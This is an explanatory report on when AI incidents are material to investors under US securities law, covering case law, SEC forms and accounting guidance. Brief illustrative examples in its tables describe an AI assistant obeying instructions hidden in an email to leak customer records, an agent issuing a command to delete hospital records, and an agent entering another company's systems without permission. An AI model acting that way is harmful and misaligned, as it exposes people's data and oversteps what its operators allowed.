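# Deciding when an AI incident is material to investors

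## The materiality test and the kinds of AI failure it is applied to

In United States securities law, a fact about a company is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Public companies have to report many material facts, and a person who knowingly misstates one while selling shares commits fraud. The Supreme Court wrote this general standard in the 1970s for a takeover dispute, and courts have since applied it to merger talks and drug side effects. Lawyers now have to apply it to a chatbot's false answer or an alarming laboratory test result.

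The matter became more pressing in 2026, when SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

### Filings and enforcement

Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company must file a registration statement before it offers securities to the public, unless an exception applies. For an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, the registration statement is usually Form S-1. Its main part, the prospectus, goes to buyers. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also requires some companies to file ongoing reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These are companies with shares on a US exchange, companies whose registration statement has taken effect, and private companies with more than $10 million in assets and either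 at least 2,000 shareholders of record or at least 500 who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise.

A reporting company files a Form 10-K every year and a Form 10-Q for each of the first three quarters. It also files a Form 8-K, normally within four business days, when a specified event occurs, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor. An SEC regulation prescribes what goes into the 10-K and 10-Q. The required risk factors section must discuss the material factors that make an investment in the company speculative or risky.

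The SEC enforces the rules through civil cases, the Department of Justice through criminal prosecutions, and investors through their own lawsuits, as the department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondents* explains in a shareholder suit against Facebook. The most general rule they use is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted under the 1934 Act. It forbids schemes to defraud, untrue statements of material fact, and the omission of material facts needed to keep a speaker's statements from being misleading.

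### The reasonable investor and the total mix

The definition of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). In February 1969, National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries from TSC's founder and his family. The founder and his son left the board, and five National nominees joined it, filling half of its ten seats. In October the board, with those nominees abstaining, approved a plan to sell all of TSC's assets to National. TSC's shareholders would receive National preferred stock and warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The two companies issued a joint proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders for their votes, and the shareholders approved the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued over what the statement had left out.

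Some of the omissions concerned how much control National had over TSC. The statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, that another National executive chaired its executive committee, or that both companies had told the SEC that National might count as TSC's parent. The statement also omitted information about the price. An investment bank had called the terms fair, citing among other things a substantial premium over the market price of TSC's shares. Two weeks later, the bank said in a letter that it had valued the warrants at about $3.50 each, while their market price shortly before the statement went out was $5.25. The appeals court calculated that the lower figure reduced the premium on TSC's common stock from 22% to 2%.

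The appeals court ruled for Northway on these points without a trial, defining material facts as all those a reasonable shareholder *might* consider important. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, adopted an earlier judge's complaint that "might" was "too suggestive of mere possibility, however unlikely". He also warned that liability under the proxy rules can be very large, and that managers who fear it may protect themselves by disclosing everything, burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

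The Court therefore replaced "might" with "would" and required a substantial likelihood. An omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The plaintiff must show that the fact would probably have carried real weight in the decision, but does not have to prove that it would have changed anyone's vote. Marshall also worded the test a second way, which lawyers quote just as often, as a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have viewed the fact as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

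The dispute over control best shows how the total mix works. Because the proxy statement had prominently reported National's 34% stake and its five board seats, the Court could not call the two chairmanships so obviously important that no trial was needed. Marshall added in a footnote that the statement would have been misleading as a matter of law if the companies had hidden the stake and the five seats. A fact's importance therefore depends on what information investors already have. If millions of people have watched a video of a chatbot making racist remarks, those remarks add less to the mix than an unpublished finding that the fault behind them has no known fix.

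The justices left the question about the price for trial, even though one calculation had reduced the premium on the common stock almost to nothing. They reasoned that materiality is a mixed question of law and fact, which a judge may decide for the plaintiff without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ. A company weighing an AI failure can seldom be certain in advance how a court would rule. The opinion also gives some support to disclosure. Marshall wrote that courts should resolve doubts about how critical a piece of information was in favour of the shareholders, because management controls the contents of a proxy statement.

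*TSC* was about shareholder voting. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Court applied *TSC*'s definition of materiality to Rule 10b-5, where the investor's decision is whether to buy, sell or hold. It also endorsed a probability-magnitude test for events that may never happen.

### What else a plaintiff has to prove

Materiality is one part of a claim. The Department of Justice lists six elements that a private investor must establish under Rule 10b-5:

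1. The defendant made a material misrepresentation or omission.
2. The defendant acted with scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in the lower courts, a sufficiently serious recklessness.
3. The deception had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on the deception, which courts will often presume when the shares trade in an efficient market, because the price there reflects public statements.
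5. The investor suffered an economic loss.
6. The deception caused that loss, typically because the price fell when the truth came out.

The SEC does not have to prove reliance, loss or causation. Both the SEC and private plaintiffs must prove scienter, so a company that honestly misreads its own test results has not committed fraud under this rule, however important the results were. A company can also lawfully stay silent about a material fact unless it has a duty to disclose it. Section 11 of the 1933 Act lets buyers in a public offering sue the company over a materially false registration statement without proving scienter.

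### Four kinds of event

Strictly defined, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. Investors may also care about events that harm nobody, and the question of whether to disclose arises for four kinds of event in all.

| Kind of event | Meaning | Example | Who tends to know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot misbehaviour | A chatbot in public use produces output, or takes an action, that its operator did not intend and that misleads, offends or harms people | An airline's chatbot gives a customer refund terms that the airline does not offer | Users |
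| Model regression | A loss of quality or reliability in a model after an update, or in a new model compared with an earlier one | After an update, programs from a coding assistant fail their tests twice as often | Users and the developer, at about the same time |
| Safety-evaluation finding | A result from testing a model for dangerous abilities or unwanted behaviour, before or after release | Shortly before a launch, testers find that a model can guide a novice through a serious cyberattack | The developer or its outside testers |
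| Near-miss | An event that could have caused serious harm but did not | An AI agent issues a command to delete a hospital's patient records, and an engineer cancels it in time | The developer or its customer |

The categories sometimes overlap. For instance, a developer may discover a regression through a safety evaluation if a new model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the old one.

The last column matters because materiality is judged against the total mix of information available to investors. Users post a chatbot's misbehaviour online within hours, so investors can read about it, but they usually don't know its cause, extent or likely cost. A bad safety evaluation may exist only in an internal file, so disclosing it would change what investors know far more. Secrecy does not make a fact material, though. Developers run many tests, and most of the unpublished results would not interest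 a reasonable investor.

### Why investors and not victims

Courts judge materiality from the position of a reasonable investor deciding what to do with shares. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in *TSC* that this test is objective, so a shareholder's strong personal concern about AI safety does not determine whether an incident is material. Several earlier appeals-court decisions, which the opinion cites in a footnote, had tied materiality to facts that might affect the value of the securities. The seriousness of an injury to a user or bystander matters only so far as it bears on the investor's decision.

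The materiality test can treat a death as immaterial and a less reliable product as material, which can look perverse. Suppose a listed company has revenue of $40 billion, pre-tax income of $8 billion and a market value of $200 billion. Its chatbot encourages a distressed user towards suicide, the user dies, and the company pays the family $20 million. Few products do graver harm, but the payment is 0.25% of one year's pre-tax income. If nothing further follows, a court could well find the event immaterial. Suppose instead that an update makes the company's coding model somewhat less reliable. Nobody is hurt, but customers who bring in $4 billion a year, a tenth of revenue, begin moving to a rival. A reasonable investor would very probably want to know about that.

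Harm to the public often hurts shareholders later, through lawsuits, regulatory action or lost customers. The Facebook case, which predates the present generation of AI, is an example. About 270,000 people took a personality quiz on the site, and the academic who had built it also obtained data on tens of millions of their friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, in a breach of users' privacy. When newspapers reported the scale of this in March 2018, governments opened investigations and a campaign urged people to delete their accounts. The Department of Justice records that Facebook's shares fell almost 7% on the first trading day and nearly 18% within a week. The company later paid $100 million to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors, and a $5 billion penalty to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, for deceiving users.

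An event can therefore be immaterial to investors and still do serious harm. Securities law is designed to protect investors, so it does not cover some of the AI failures that matter most to everyone else. Product-liability and consumer-protection law deal with injuries to the public.

### Which developers are public

Most of the leading American developers must now file regular reports with the SEC, with OpenAI the main exception. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta have traded on Nasdaq for many years, and SpaceX joined them in June 2026. SpaceX's *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026) lists an offering of 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in total. The total rose to $85.7 billion after the banks managing the sale used their option to buy extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

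Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began the process of going public by confidentially submitting a draft Form S-1, which let SEC staff review its disclosures before the public saw them. It filed the Form S-1 publicly on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026). On 18 November the SEC declared the registration effective, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, with trading on Nasdaq due to begin the next morning (Anthropic, 2026). That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

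The BBC called Anthropic the first purely AI-focused company to offer shares to the public, a description Inquisitr repeats. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising, so it could absorb the kind of model failure that would threaten a large part of Anthropic's income. The same event may therefore be material at Anthropic but not at Alphabet.

OpenAI is still private. It submitted confidential IPO paperwork in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), but a confidential draft does not require a company to publish annual or quarterly reports. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not go public in 2026 and gave AI safety as a reason, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that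 the expected date has since moved to the first half of 2027.

In the meantime, OpenAI sells shares privately on a scale that few public companies match. By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026). On 1 December, EconoTimes described a plan to raise up to $20 billion at the same valuation, which the company had scaled down after investors showed less interest than it expected.

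Rule 10b-5 covers sales of private company shares because it applies to the purchase or sale of "any security", whether or not the security trades on an exchange. If an executive of a private developer tells a prospective investor that a new model passed its safety tests, knowing that it failed them, the investor and the SEC may each have a claim. Unlike a buyer in an efficient public market, a private buyer generally has to show direct reliance on the false statement, because a court will not presume that the buyer relied on it through the share price. The total mix of information also differs, because a private company publishes no annual report and a buyer may know little beyond the news and whatever the company chose to share.

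## Finding out whether the company has a duty to speak

A company has to announce a material AI failure only if something specific creates a duty to speak, such as an earlier statement that the failure makes misleading, a form that requires the information, or a sale of shares. The disclosure committee, the executives and lawyers who decide what the company reports, therefore has to check for such a duty as well as judge whether the incident is material.

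### Pure omissions and half-truths

The leading case on silence is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. et al. v. Moab Partners, L. P., et al* (2024). Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business whose large terminals stored liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, a refining by-product that is about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and Macquarie's shares fell about 41%.

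Moab Partners, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5. It relied on Item 303 of Regulation S-K, an SEC requirement that companies describe in their filings known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their results materially. Moab argued that Macquarie had to describe the cap as one of these trends and that leaving it out was enough for a fraud claim. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that view.

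Justice Sotomayor's opinion distinguishes pure omissions from half-truths. A child who eats a whole cake makes a pure omission if he tells his parents nothing, and tells a half-truth if he says only that he had dessert. Clause (b) of Rule 10b-5 forbids an omission only if it makes the "statements made" misleading, so an investor who sues under it must first identify a statement. Moab argued that investors know about Item 303, so they take a filing that mentions no trend to mean that there is none. The Court answered that this reasoning would turn every missing item into a half-truth. It also noted that Congress had created liability for pure omissions in Section 11 of the 1933 Act, using words that Rule 10b-5 lacks.

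Suppose the example company's engineers find a fault in its most popular model that will take a year to fix. If the company has told investors nothing that bears on the model's reliability, investors probably cannot sue under clause (b), even if Item 303 required the company to describe the fault. The SEC can still bring a case for breaching Item 303 in that case. If the chief executive knew about the fault and told analysts last week that customers were staying because the model was so reliable, investors have a statement to sue over.

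The justices declined to decide what counts as a "statement made", when a statement is a misleading half-truth, or whether clauses (a) and (c) of the rule, which forbid fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. When the case returned to the appeals court, the judges asked the parties whether Moab's complaint still stated a valid claim, according to the Second Circuit's *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie*.

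### The CVS ruling

An August 2026 decision about CVS Health, the American pharmacy and insurance group, applied the distinction to AI. CVS sells Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance mainly for people over 65. The government pays it a fixed sum per member, so it earns more when members use less care. CVS required doctors and patients to get approval, called prior authorization, before some treatments, and used AI to process the requests. Several pension funds sued, alleging that these practices had raised profits while executives gave investors other explanations for the increase. CVS's annual report for 2022, for example, attributed a $972 million rise in adjusted operating income primarily to the easing of COVID-19, strong underlying performance and membership growth.

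Executives also assured investors that the 2024 forecast fully reflected trends in members' use of care. According to the funds, CVS was by then phasing out the AI tools and had not accounted for the effect in that forecast. On 1 May 2024 the company reported results far below expectations, and its shares fell 16.8%, a loss of $14 billion.

In *Louisiana Sheriffs' Pension and Relief Fund v. CVS Health Corporation*, Judge Garnett (2026) allowed claims that these statements were half-truths to go ahead. Executives had listed what a reasonable investor would take to be all the main causes of the company's success. CVS objected that the funds had not shown its use of AI to be illegal and had not disputed its reported figures. Garnett held that neither point mattered, because the claim was about the reasons for the results, and leaving out a lawful practice can also mislead investors. In 2021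 the chief executive had said that CVS was using AI to simplify prior authorization, and Garnett counted this remark as evidence that the chief executive knew about the practice.

The funds also lost on another set of statements, in which CVS said its insurance arm was "committed to responsible AI". Garnett dismissed that claim because the plaintiffs had identified no accepted meaning of "responsible" to test the statements against. Courts call such vague self-praise puffery and assume that investors do not rely on it.

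The ruling is preliminary. Garnett had to assume the allegations were true, and the case now moves to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence, according to BFA (2026), a law firm that represents the plaintiffs. Internal CVS documents obtained by a Senate subcommittee estimated the savings from denying authorization requests at $1.1 billion. The AI tools could approve requests but could not deny them on their own, so this figure, which is central to the ruling, is weak evidence of what AI alone saved. The one AI project for which Garnett gives a separate figure was expected to save $77.3 million over three years. CVS may persuade a jury that AI was never a main driver of its results, although the claim covers prior authorization and AI together.

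For an AI developer, specific statements carry most of the risk. "We take safety seriously" would probably pass as puffery, but "Every model passes our cyberattack tests before release" is a factual claim that becomes false the first time the company releases a model that failed. Reassurance after an incident can also mislead. Mondaq's *Southern District of New York Grants Motion to Dismiss Securities Class Action* describes a cancer diagnostics company that said an investigation concerned only a few contracts and customers, without mentioning how much revenue they brought in. A New York court held that the company had told half-truths, but dismissed the suit. A developer that says an outage hit "a small number of customers" takes the same risk if those customers supply a third of its revenue.

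### What annual and quarterly reports must cover

Even a company that has said nothing about a problem must make the disclosures required in its periodic reports. Three items of Regulation S-K are the most likely to apply to an AI incident.

Item 303 governs management's discussion and analysis, the part of the 10-K and 10-Q in which managers explain the company's results. It covers known trends and uncertainties that have had, or are "reasonably likely" to have, a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC places "reasonably likely" below "more likely than not" and above "remote". Under its long-standing guidance, managers first ask whether the trend is reasonably likely to continue or come about. If they conclude that it is not, they can leave it out. Otherwise, they must assume that it will happen and disclose it, unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely.

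The example company's less reliable coding model is driving away customers who supply a tenth of its revenue. The managers know customers are leaving and cannot say this will stop, so they must assume the company will lose all of these customers. Losing a tenth of revenue would very probably be material, so the trend belongs in the next report. If the managers had seen only a few complaints and no cancellations, they might reasonably have decided there was no trend to report yet.

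Under Item 105, a company sets out its risk factors in its 10-K. It must add any material changes in its 10-Qs, so a newly discovered weakness in a model can require a mid-year update. The SEC discourages generic warnings that could apply to any business. A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility.

Item 103 covers material legal proceedings other than routine litigation, including those the company knows a government authority is contemplating. It exempts a claim for damages of no more than 10% of the company's current assets, which are cash and other assets it expects to turn into cash within a year. If the example company has current assets of $30 billion, the limit is $3 billion, and one family's $20 million suit over a chatbot falls far below it. However, a company must add together cases that raise largely the same legal and factual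 issues. If 160 families brought similar $20 million suits, the total would be $3.2 billion and the exemption would no longer apply.

These items leave gaps in time. A large company's 10-Q is due 40 days after the quarter ends, and its 10-K 60 days after the year ends. If the company discovers a problem the day after filing a 10-Q, its next periodic report may be three months away, or nearly four if that report is the 10-K.

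### What a company reports between filings

Form 8-K partly fills these gaps. It has no item specifically for AI incidents, although one has been proposed, so a company has to fit an incident into the existing items.

| Form 8-K item | When a company uses it | Compulsory? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05, material cybersecurity incidents | The company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material | Yes, within four business days of the decision | An intruder copies an unreleased model |
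| 2.06, material impairments | The board or authorised officers conclude that accounting rules require a material write-down of an asset | Yes, within four business days, unless they reach the conclusion while preparing the next periodic report and disclose it there on time | A company closes an AI business that it bought and writes off much of the price |
| 7.01, Regulation FD disclosure | The company wants to publish information that it has given, or is about to give, to selected investors | The form is optional, but publication may not be | An executive tells one analyst that a launch has failed |
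| 8.01, other events | The company thinks an event is important to shareholders | No | A company explains why its chatbot gave customers dangerous advice |

Item 2.06 often does not apply to a failed training run, because developers usually record the cost of training a model as an expense straight away and so have no asset to write down.

Item 7.01 takes its name from Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which stops companies from giving material news only to favoured investors. If an executive deliberately tells an analyst or a large shareholder a material fact, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish within 24 hours of a senior official learning of it or by the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later. The rule does not apply if the listener has agreed to keep the information confidential.

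Companies can often choose between Items 7.01 and 8.01. Information disclosed under Item 7.01 does not automatically become part of the company's registration statements, which reduces the company's exposure to Section 11 liability. Rule 10b-5 applies to disclosures under both items.

Stock exchanges come closest to imposing a general duty to disclose. Nasdaq requires listed companies to disclose material information promptly, except in unusual circumstances. Nasdaq enforces this rule itself, and its most severe penalty is delisting. Courts have generally not let investors sue over a breach. State and EU laws may separately require a developer to report a safety incident to a regulator.

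### Which AI events are cybersecurity incidents

Item 1.05 is the only one of these items that requires a quick report of an operational failure, and it covers only cybersecurity incidents. Item 106 of Regulation S-K defines a cybersecurity incident as "an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related unauthorized occurrences". The occurrence must be "on or conducted through" the filing company's information systems, and it must jeopardize the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of those systems or any information in them.

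| AI event | Cybersecurity incident? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak through a manipulated prompt: an attacker hides instructions in an email, and the company's AI assistant follows them and sends out customer records | Yes | Nobody authorised the release, and it exposes confidential information |
| Hallucinated answer: a chatbot invents a refund policy | Normally no | The answer is false, but the company's systems and stored information are intact |
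| Outage: customers cannot reach a model for a day | Yes if an attacker caused it, uncertain if the company's own update did | The system is unavailable, but the occurrence may not be "unauthorized" |
| Stolen model: an intruder copies a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Yes | The intruder has taken confidential information from the company's systems |
| An agent enters another company's systems without permission | Usually yes for the company it enters, usually no for the company that runs the agent | The operator's own systems and information are not in danger |

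The outage is the hardest to classify. When the SEC adopted the definition in 2023, it said that an accident can be an unauthorised occurrence and gave the example of a company that exposes customer data by mistake, so a faulty update that takes a model offline might qualify. But the company did authorise the update, and in the SEC's example outsiders gained unauthorised access. A cautious company would assess whether such an outage is material and record why it did or did not treat the outage as a cybersecurity incident.

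Whether the other cases count as cybersecurity incidents also depends on the facts. A hallucination is more like one if an agent overwrites the company's records with the invented answer, because that damages the integrity of stored information. An agent's intrusion may count as an incident for its operator if the agent breaks into a cloud service the operator uses, because the SEC's definition of information systems covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. A rival that imitates a model by sending it millions of questions through fake accounts breaks the developer's terms of use, but whether this endangers confidential information is debatable, because the service answers any customer.

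Under this definition, incidents that cause the same loss can carry different reporting duties. If hackers take the example company's model offline and the company loses $500 million of business, it must file an 8-K soon after deciding that the incident is material. If it loses the same amount because the model starts giving bad answers, none of these 8-K items requires it to report, and investors may have to wait for the next 10-Q.

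### When the four days begin

Under Item 1.05, the company has four business days to file after it decides that the incident is material. Suppose the example company discovers on Monday, 1 March 2027 that someone has copied a model. Its disclosure committee investigates and, on Wednesday, 10 March, decides that the theft is material. The four business days are Thursday, Friday, Monday and Tuesday, so the company must file by 16 March, 15 days after the discovery.

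A company cannot postpone the deadline by refusing to decide. It must make the materiality decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. The SEC's 2023 release gives an example of unreasonable delay in which a company deliberately puts off a committee meeting beyond the time its members normally need to gather. A company may take time to learn what the thief copied, but it does not need to know everything before it decides. If the stolen model earns a quarter of the company's revenue, the committee could probably call the theft material before engineers know how the intruder got in.

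The 8-K must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing, and any material effects it has had or is reasonably likely to have on the company. If the company does not yet know some of this, it must file anyway, note what is missing, and amend the form within four business days of finding out. It can leave out technical details if disclosing them would hinder its response. The US Attorney General can delay publication, at first for up to 30 days, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The theft of a frontier model with dangerous abilities could plausibly meet that standard.

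SEC staff advised companies in 2024 to use Item 8.01 for an incident that is immaterial or that they have not finished assessing. That way, a filing under Item 1.05 continues to mean that an incident is material. If the company later decides that the incident is material, it must file again under Item 1.05 within four business days. Under an SEC rule, failing to file under Item 1.05 or 2.06 is not by itself fraud under Rule 10b-5, although the SEC can still penalise it as a reporting violation.

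### Omissions when a company sells shares to the public

The law is much stricter about registration statements. Section 11 covers the omission of a material fact "required" to be included, as well as falsehoods and half-truths, so a buyer can sue over a pure omission. Form S-1 requires the disclosures in Items 103, 105 and 303. If a developer knows before its IPO that customers are abandoning its main model, and Item 303 requires it to describe that trend, it can be liable for leaving the trend out even if nothing else in the registration statement relates to it.

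The company has few defences. It can show that the buyer already knew the truth, or that the shares fell for another reason. Directors and the banks that managed the sale can escape liability if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document. A buyer who paid $50 in the offering for shares worth $35 at the time of the suit can claim $15 a share, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had other causes.

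Courts judge a registration statement as of the date it took effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November 2026, so a model failure that began the following week could not make it misleading, but omitting a serious test result already in the company's files might. Buyers must sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the omission, and no later than three years after the offering. They must also show that their shares came from that offering, which becomes difficult once employees and early investors start selling shares that the registration statement did not cover.

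### Correcting, updating and trading

A company's earlier statements can later create a duty to speak. Most courts that have considered the question recognise a duty to correct a statement once the company learns that it was wrong when made. For example, a developer might tell investors that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests in testing, then discover that a software error inflated the score and the true figure was 80%. If the difference is material, the developer should publish the correction promptly.

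A duty to update would apply to a statement that was true when made but that later events made misleading. For example, a developer might announce in January that a new model will launch in March, and the model might then fail its tests in February. Some courts require an update when investors are still likely to be relying on a definite plan or forecast, but the federal appeals court in Chicago has rejected the duty. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Macquarie* leaves room for both this duty and the duty to correct, because each begins with a statement. But under Rule 10b-5, whether a statement is misleading depends on the circumstances in which the speaker made it, which fits a duty to correct better than a duty to update. A company can reduce the risk of having to update its claims by dating them and not promising to keep them current.

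Under a separate rule, an executive who knows a material fact that the public does not must disclose it or abstain from trading in the company's shares. The same applies to the company when it buys back its shares or sells new ones. The rule doesn't force anyone to publish a bad safety evaluation, because they can choose not to trade. While a company is working out whether an incident is material, it should stop insiders' trades and its own buybacks. If the incident is material, the halt should last until investors know about it.

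This rule also helps explain why the law tolerates corporate silence. In *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a printer who had bought shares after working out from confidential documents which companies were takeover targets. He owed the sellers no duty, so his silence was not fraud. Langevoort (2025) argues that the Court could have confined this reasoning to insider trading. The Court instead extended it to companies' own disclosures in a footnote to *Basic*, though the decision did not depend on that footnote. *Macquarie* quotes the same footnote for the principle that silence is not misleading unless there is a duty to speak.

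### What the SEC changed in 2026

In 2026 the SEC proposed to cut back many disclosure rules. In January its chairman, Paul Atkins, invited comments on reforming Regulation S-K, and a senior official asked for specific ways to reduce immaterial disclosure (JD Supra, *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities*). On 29 May the SEC proposed to rescind its climate disclosure rules, which had never taken effect (Cooley, *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*, 2026). On 13 November it proposed shorter disclosures about executive pay, but the existing pay disclosure requirements remain in force while it considers comments (Morrison Foerster, *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms*, 2026).

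On 10 April five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind Items 1.05 and 106, or at least to narrow them, according to freewritings.law. SIFMA (2026), one of the five, published the letter, which seeks the same relief for foreign companies that report to the SEC. Rescinding Item 106 would also remove the definition of a cybersecurity incident. The SEC does not appear to have acted on the request, and Items 103, 105 and 303 also appear unchanged as of early December. Because so many proposals are pending, a company should check the current text of any of these items before relying on it.

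On 5 May the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three 10-Qs with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. This is the proposal that would most affect the timing of AI disclosures. If the SEC adopts it, a developer that chooses the new form and discovers a failing model just after filing could go about six months before its next periodic report.

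## Measuring the size of the incident, in numbers and in kind

Once a company has a duty to speak, it must judge whether the incident is important enough to report. If it already knows what the incident cost, it can start by calculating that cost as a percentage of its income. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) is the main guidance on how far a company can rely on such a percentage. SEC staff wrote it for errors in company accounts, but courts have applied its reasoning more widely.

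### The 5% rule of thumb

In the late 1990s, more and more companies were making small adjustments to their accounts to improve reported earnings, and calling each one immaterial. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt promised that the staff would clarify the rules, and they issued the bulletin the next year, according to the SEC's announcement.

The bulletin describes a company whose errors overstate its net income by 4%. Its managers and auditor decide that the errors are immaterial because no figure is wrong by more than 5%. SEC staff reject this reasoning. They let a company start by provisionally assuming that an error below 5% is unlikely to matter, but it must then look at all the relevant circumstances, because relying on a percentage alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

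Even a small sum can change an investor's view of a company. Suppose analysts expect the example company to earn $2 billion before tax in one quarter. It earns $1.97 billion after paying $60 million in refunds for a faulty AI assistant. If it wrongly records the refunds in the following quarter, it will report $2.03 billion. The error is only about 3% of the quarter's income, but investors will believe the company beat a forecast that it missed. A fixed 5% threshold would also invite abuse, since managers could overstate income by 4.9% every year without crossing it.

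The bulletin also requires a company with several errors to assess each one separately and then all of them together. At the example company, one $60 million error is 0.75% of annual pre-tax income, but seven of them come to $420 million, or 5.25%. A company cannot cancel one material error with another. If it materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and reports the right profit.

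### The qualitative factors

SEC staff list nine qualitative factors that can make a small misstatement material, and say the list is not complete. The factors need some adapting for AI incidents, because a company can record the cost of an AI failure correctly and still tell investors nothing about the failure. It helps to ask what investors would not know if the company did not disclose the incident.

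| Factor in the bulletin | Question to ask about an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Whether the item can be measured precisely or only estimated | Is the loss a sum already paid, such as refunds, or a guess at how many customers will leave? |
| It masks a change in earnings or another trend | Would silence hide that customers have started to use the product less? |
| It hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations | Did the company meet its forecast only because it delayed refunds or repairs? |
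| It turns a loss into income, or the reverse | Does the failure push the company into a loss? |
| It concerns a part of the business that plays a significant role | Does the failure affect the product on which growth depends? |
| It affects compliance with regulation | Did the system break a law or a regulator's order? |
| It affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts | Does the failure breach a service guarantee, or let a large customer cancel? |
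| It increases managers' pay | Did executives earn a bonus that they would have lost if the company had counted the failure? |
| It conceals an unlawful transaction | Would an explanation of the failure reveal something illegal, such as a secret sale of customers' data? |

The first factor can help or hurt a company. A company can count its refunds to the dollar, so even a small error in that figure is hard to excuse. But nobody can forecast lost customers that exactly, and the accounting guidance quoted in the bulletin allows larger deviations in estimates.

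In a footnote to the bulletin, the staff say that they do not address whether events may be material to investors "for non-financial reasons". The bulletin therefore offers little direct help to a company that finds its AI model can help to build a weapon, if the finding has not yet cost the company any money. The company has to apply the general test from *TSC* instead.

### How courts extended the bulletin

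Judges may find a staff bulletin persuasive even though it is not law, as the Second Circuit did in *Ganino v. Citizens Utilities Company* (2000). Citizens, a communications and public services company, boasted of more than fifty years of uninterrupted earnings growth. Its investors alleged that it received $10.1 million in fees in 1995 for helping to finance a telephone company in Hungary, but delayed reporting them as income until the first half of 1996.

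The trial judge found that all the disputed fees for 1996, about $22 million, came to 1.7% of Citizens' revenue for the year, and ruled them immaterial without a trial. The appeals court reversed the decision because this was the wrong comparison. The investors alleged that the fees had no matching costs, so the judge should have compared them with income. Citizens also published quarterly results, so the judge should have looked at individual quarters. The $6.9 million in fees that Citizens reported in the first quarter of 1996 was 11.7% of its pre-tax income for that quarter. According to the investors, the fees also supplied all of the growth in income for the half-year and so masked a trend.

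*Ganino* concerned misstated accounts. The Second Circuit went further in *Landmen Partners, Inc. v. The Blackstone Group, L.P.* (2011), usually called *Litwin v. Blackstone*. Blackstone, an investment group, raised more than $4.5 billion in its IPO in June 2007. Buyers sued under Section 11, mainly because the registration statement did not discuss how trouble at some of Blackstone's investments might reduce its future revenue. Those investments included FGIC, a bond insurer that had insured billions of dollars of risky mortgage debt, and Freescale, a chipmaker that had lost an exclusive contract with its largest customer, Motorola.

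FGIC made up 0.4% of the assets that Blackstone managed and Freescale about 3.5%, both below 5%. The court nevertheless held that the omissions could be material. Both investments belonged to the corporate private equity business, which Blackstone had presented as the source of its reputation and a help to all its other businesses. The omissions also allegedly hid a likely fall in earnings and increased managers' pay. Blackstone argued that a gain on one investment might offset a loss on another, but the court did not accept possible gains as a reason not to disclose a material loss.

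*Litwin* is the closer precedent for an AI developer, because a model can start to fail well before the damage appears in the accounts. Under the court's reasoning, a developer could not excuse silence about a failing coding model by pointing to strong sales of its image generator.

Blackstone asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, arguing that the appeals court had considered only whether the omissions mattered to one segment, not to the whole business. The justices declined in October 2011 (SCOTUSblog, *Blackstone Group, L.P. v. Litwin*). The objection has some merit, since a company may describe several of its products as central, and not every problem with those products can be material.

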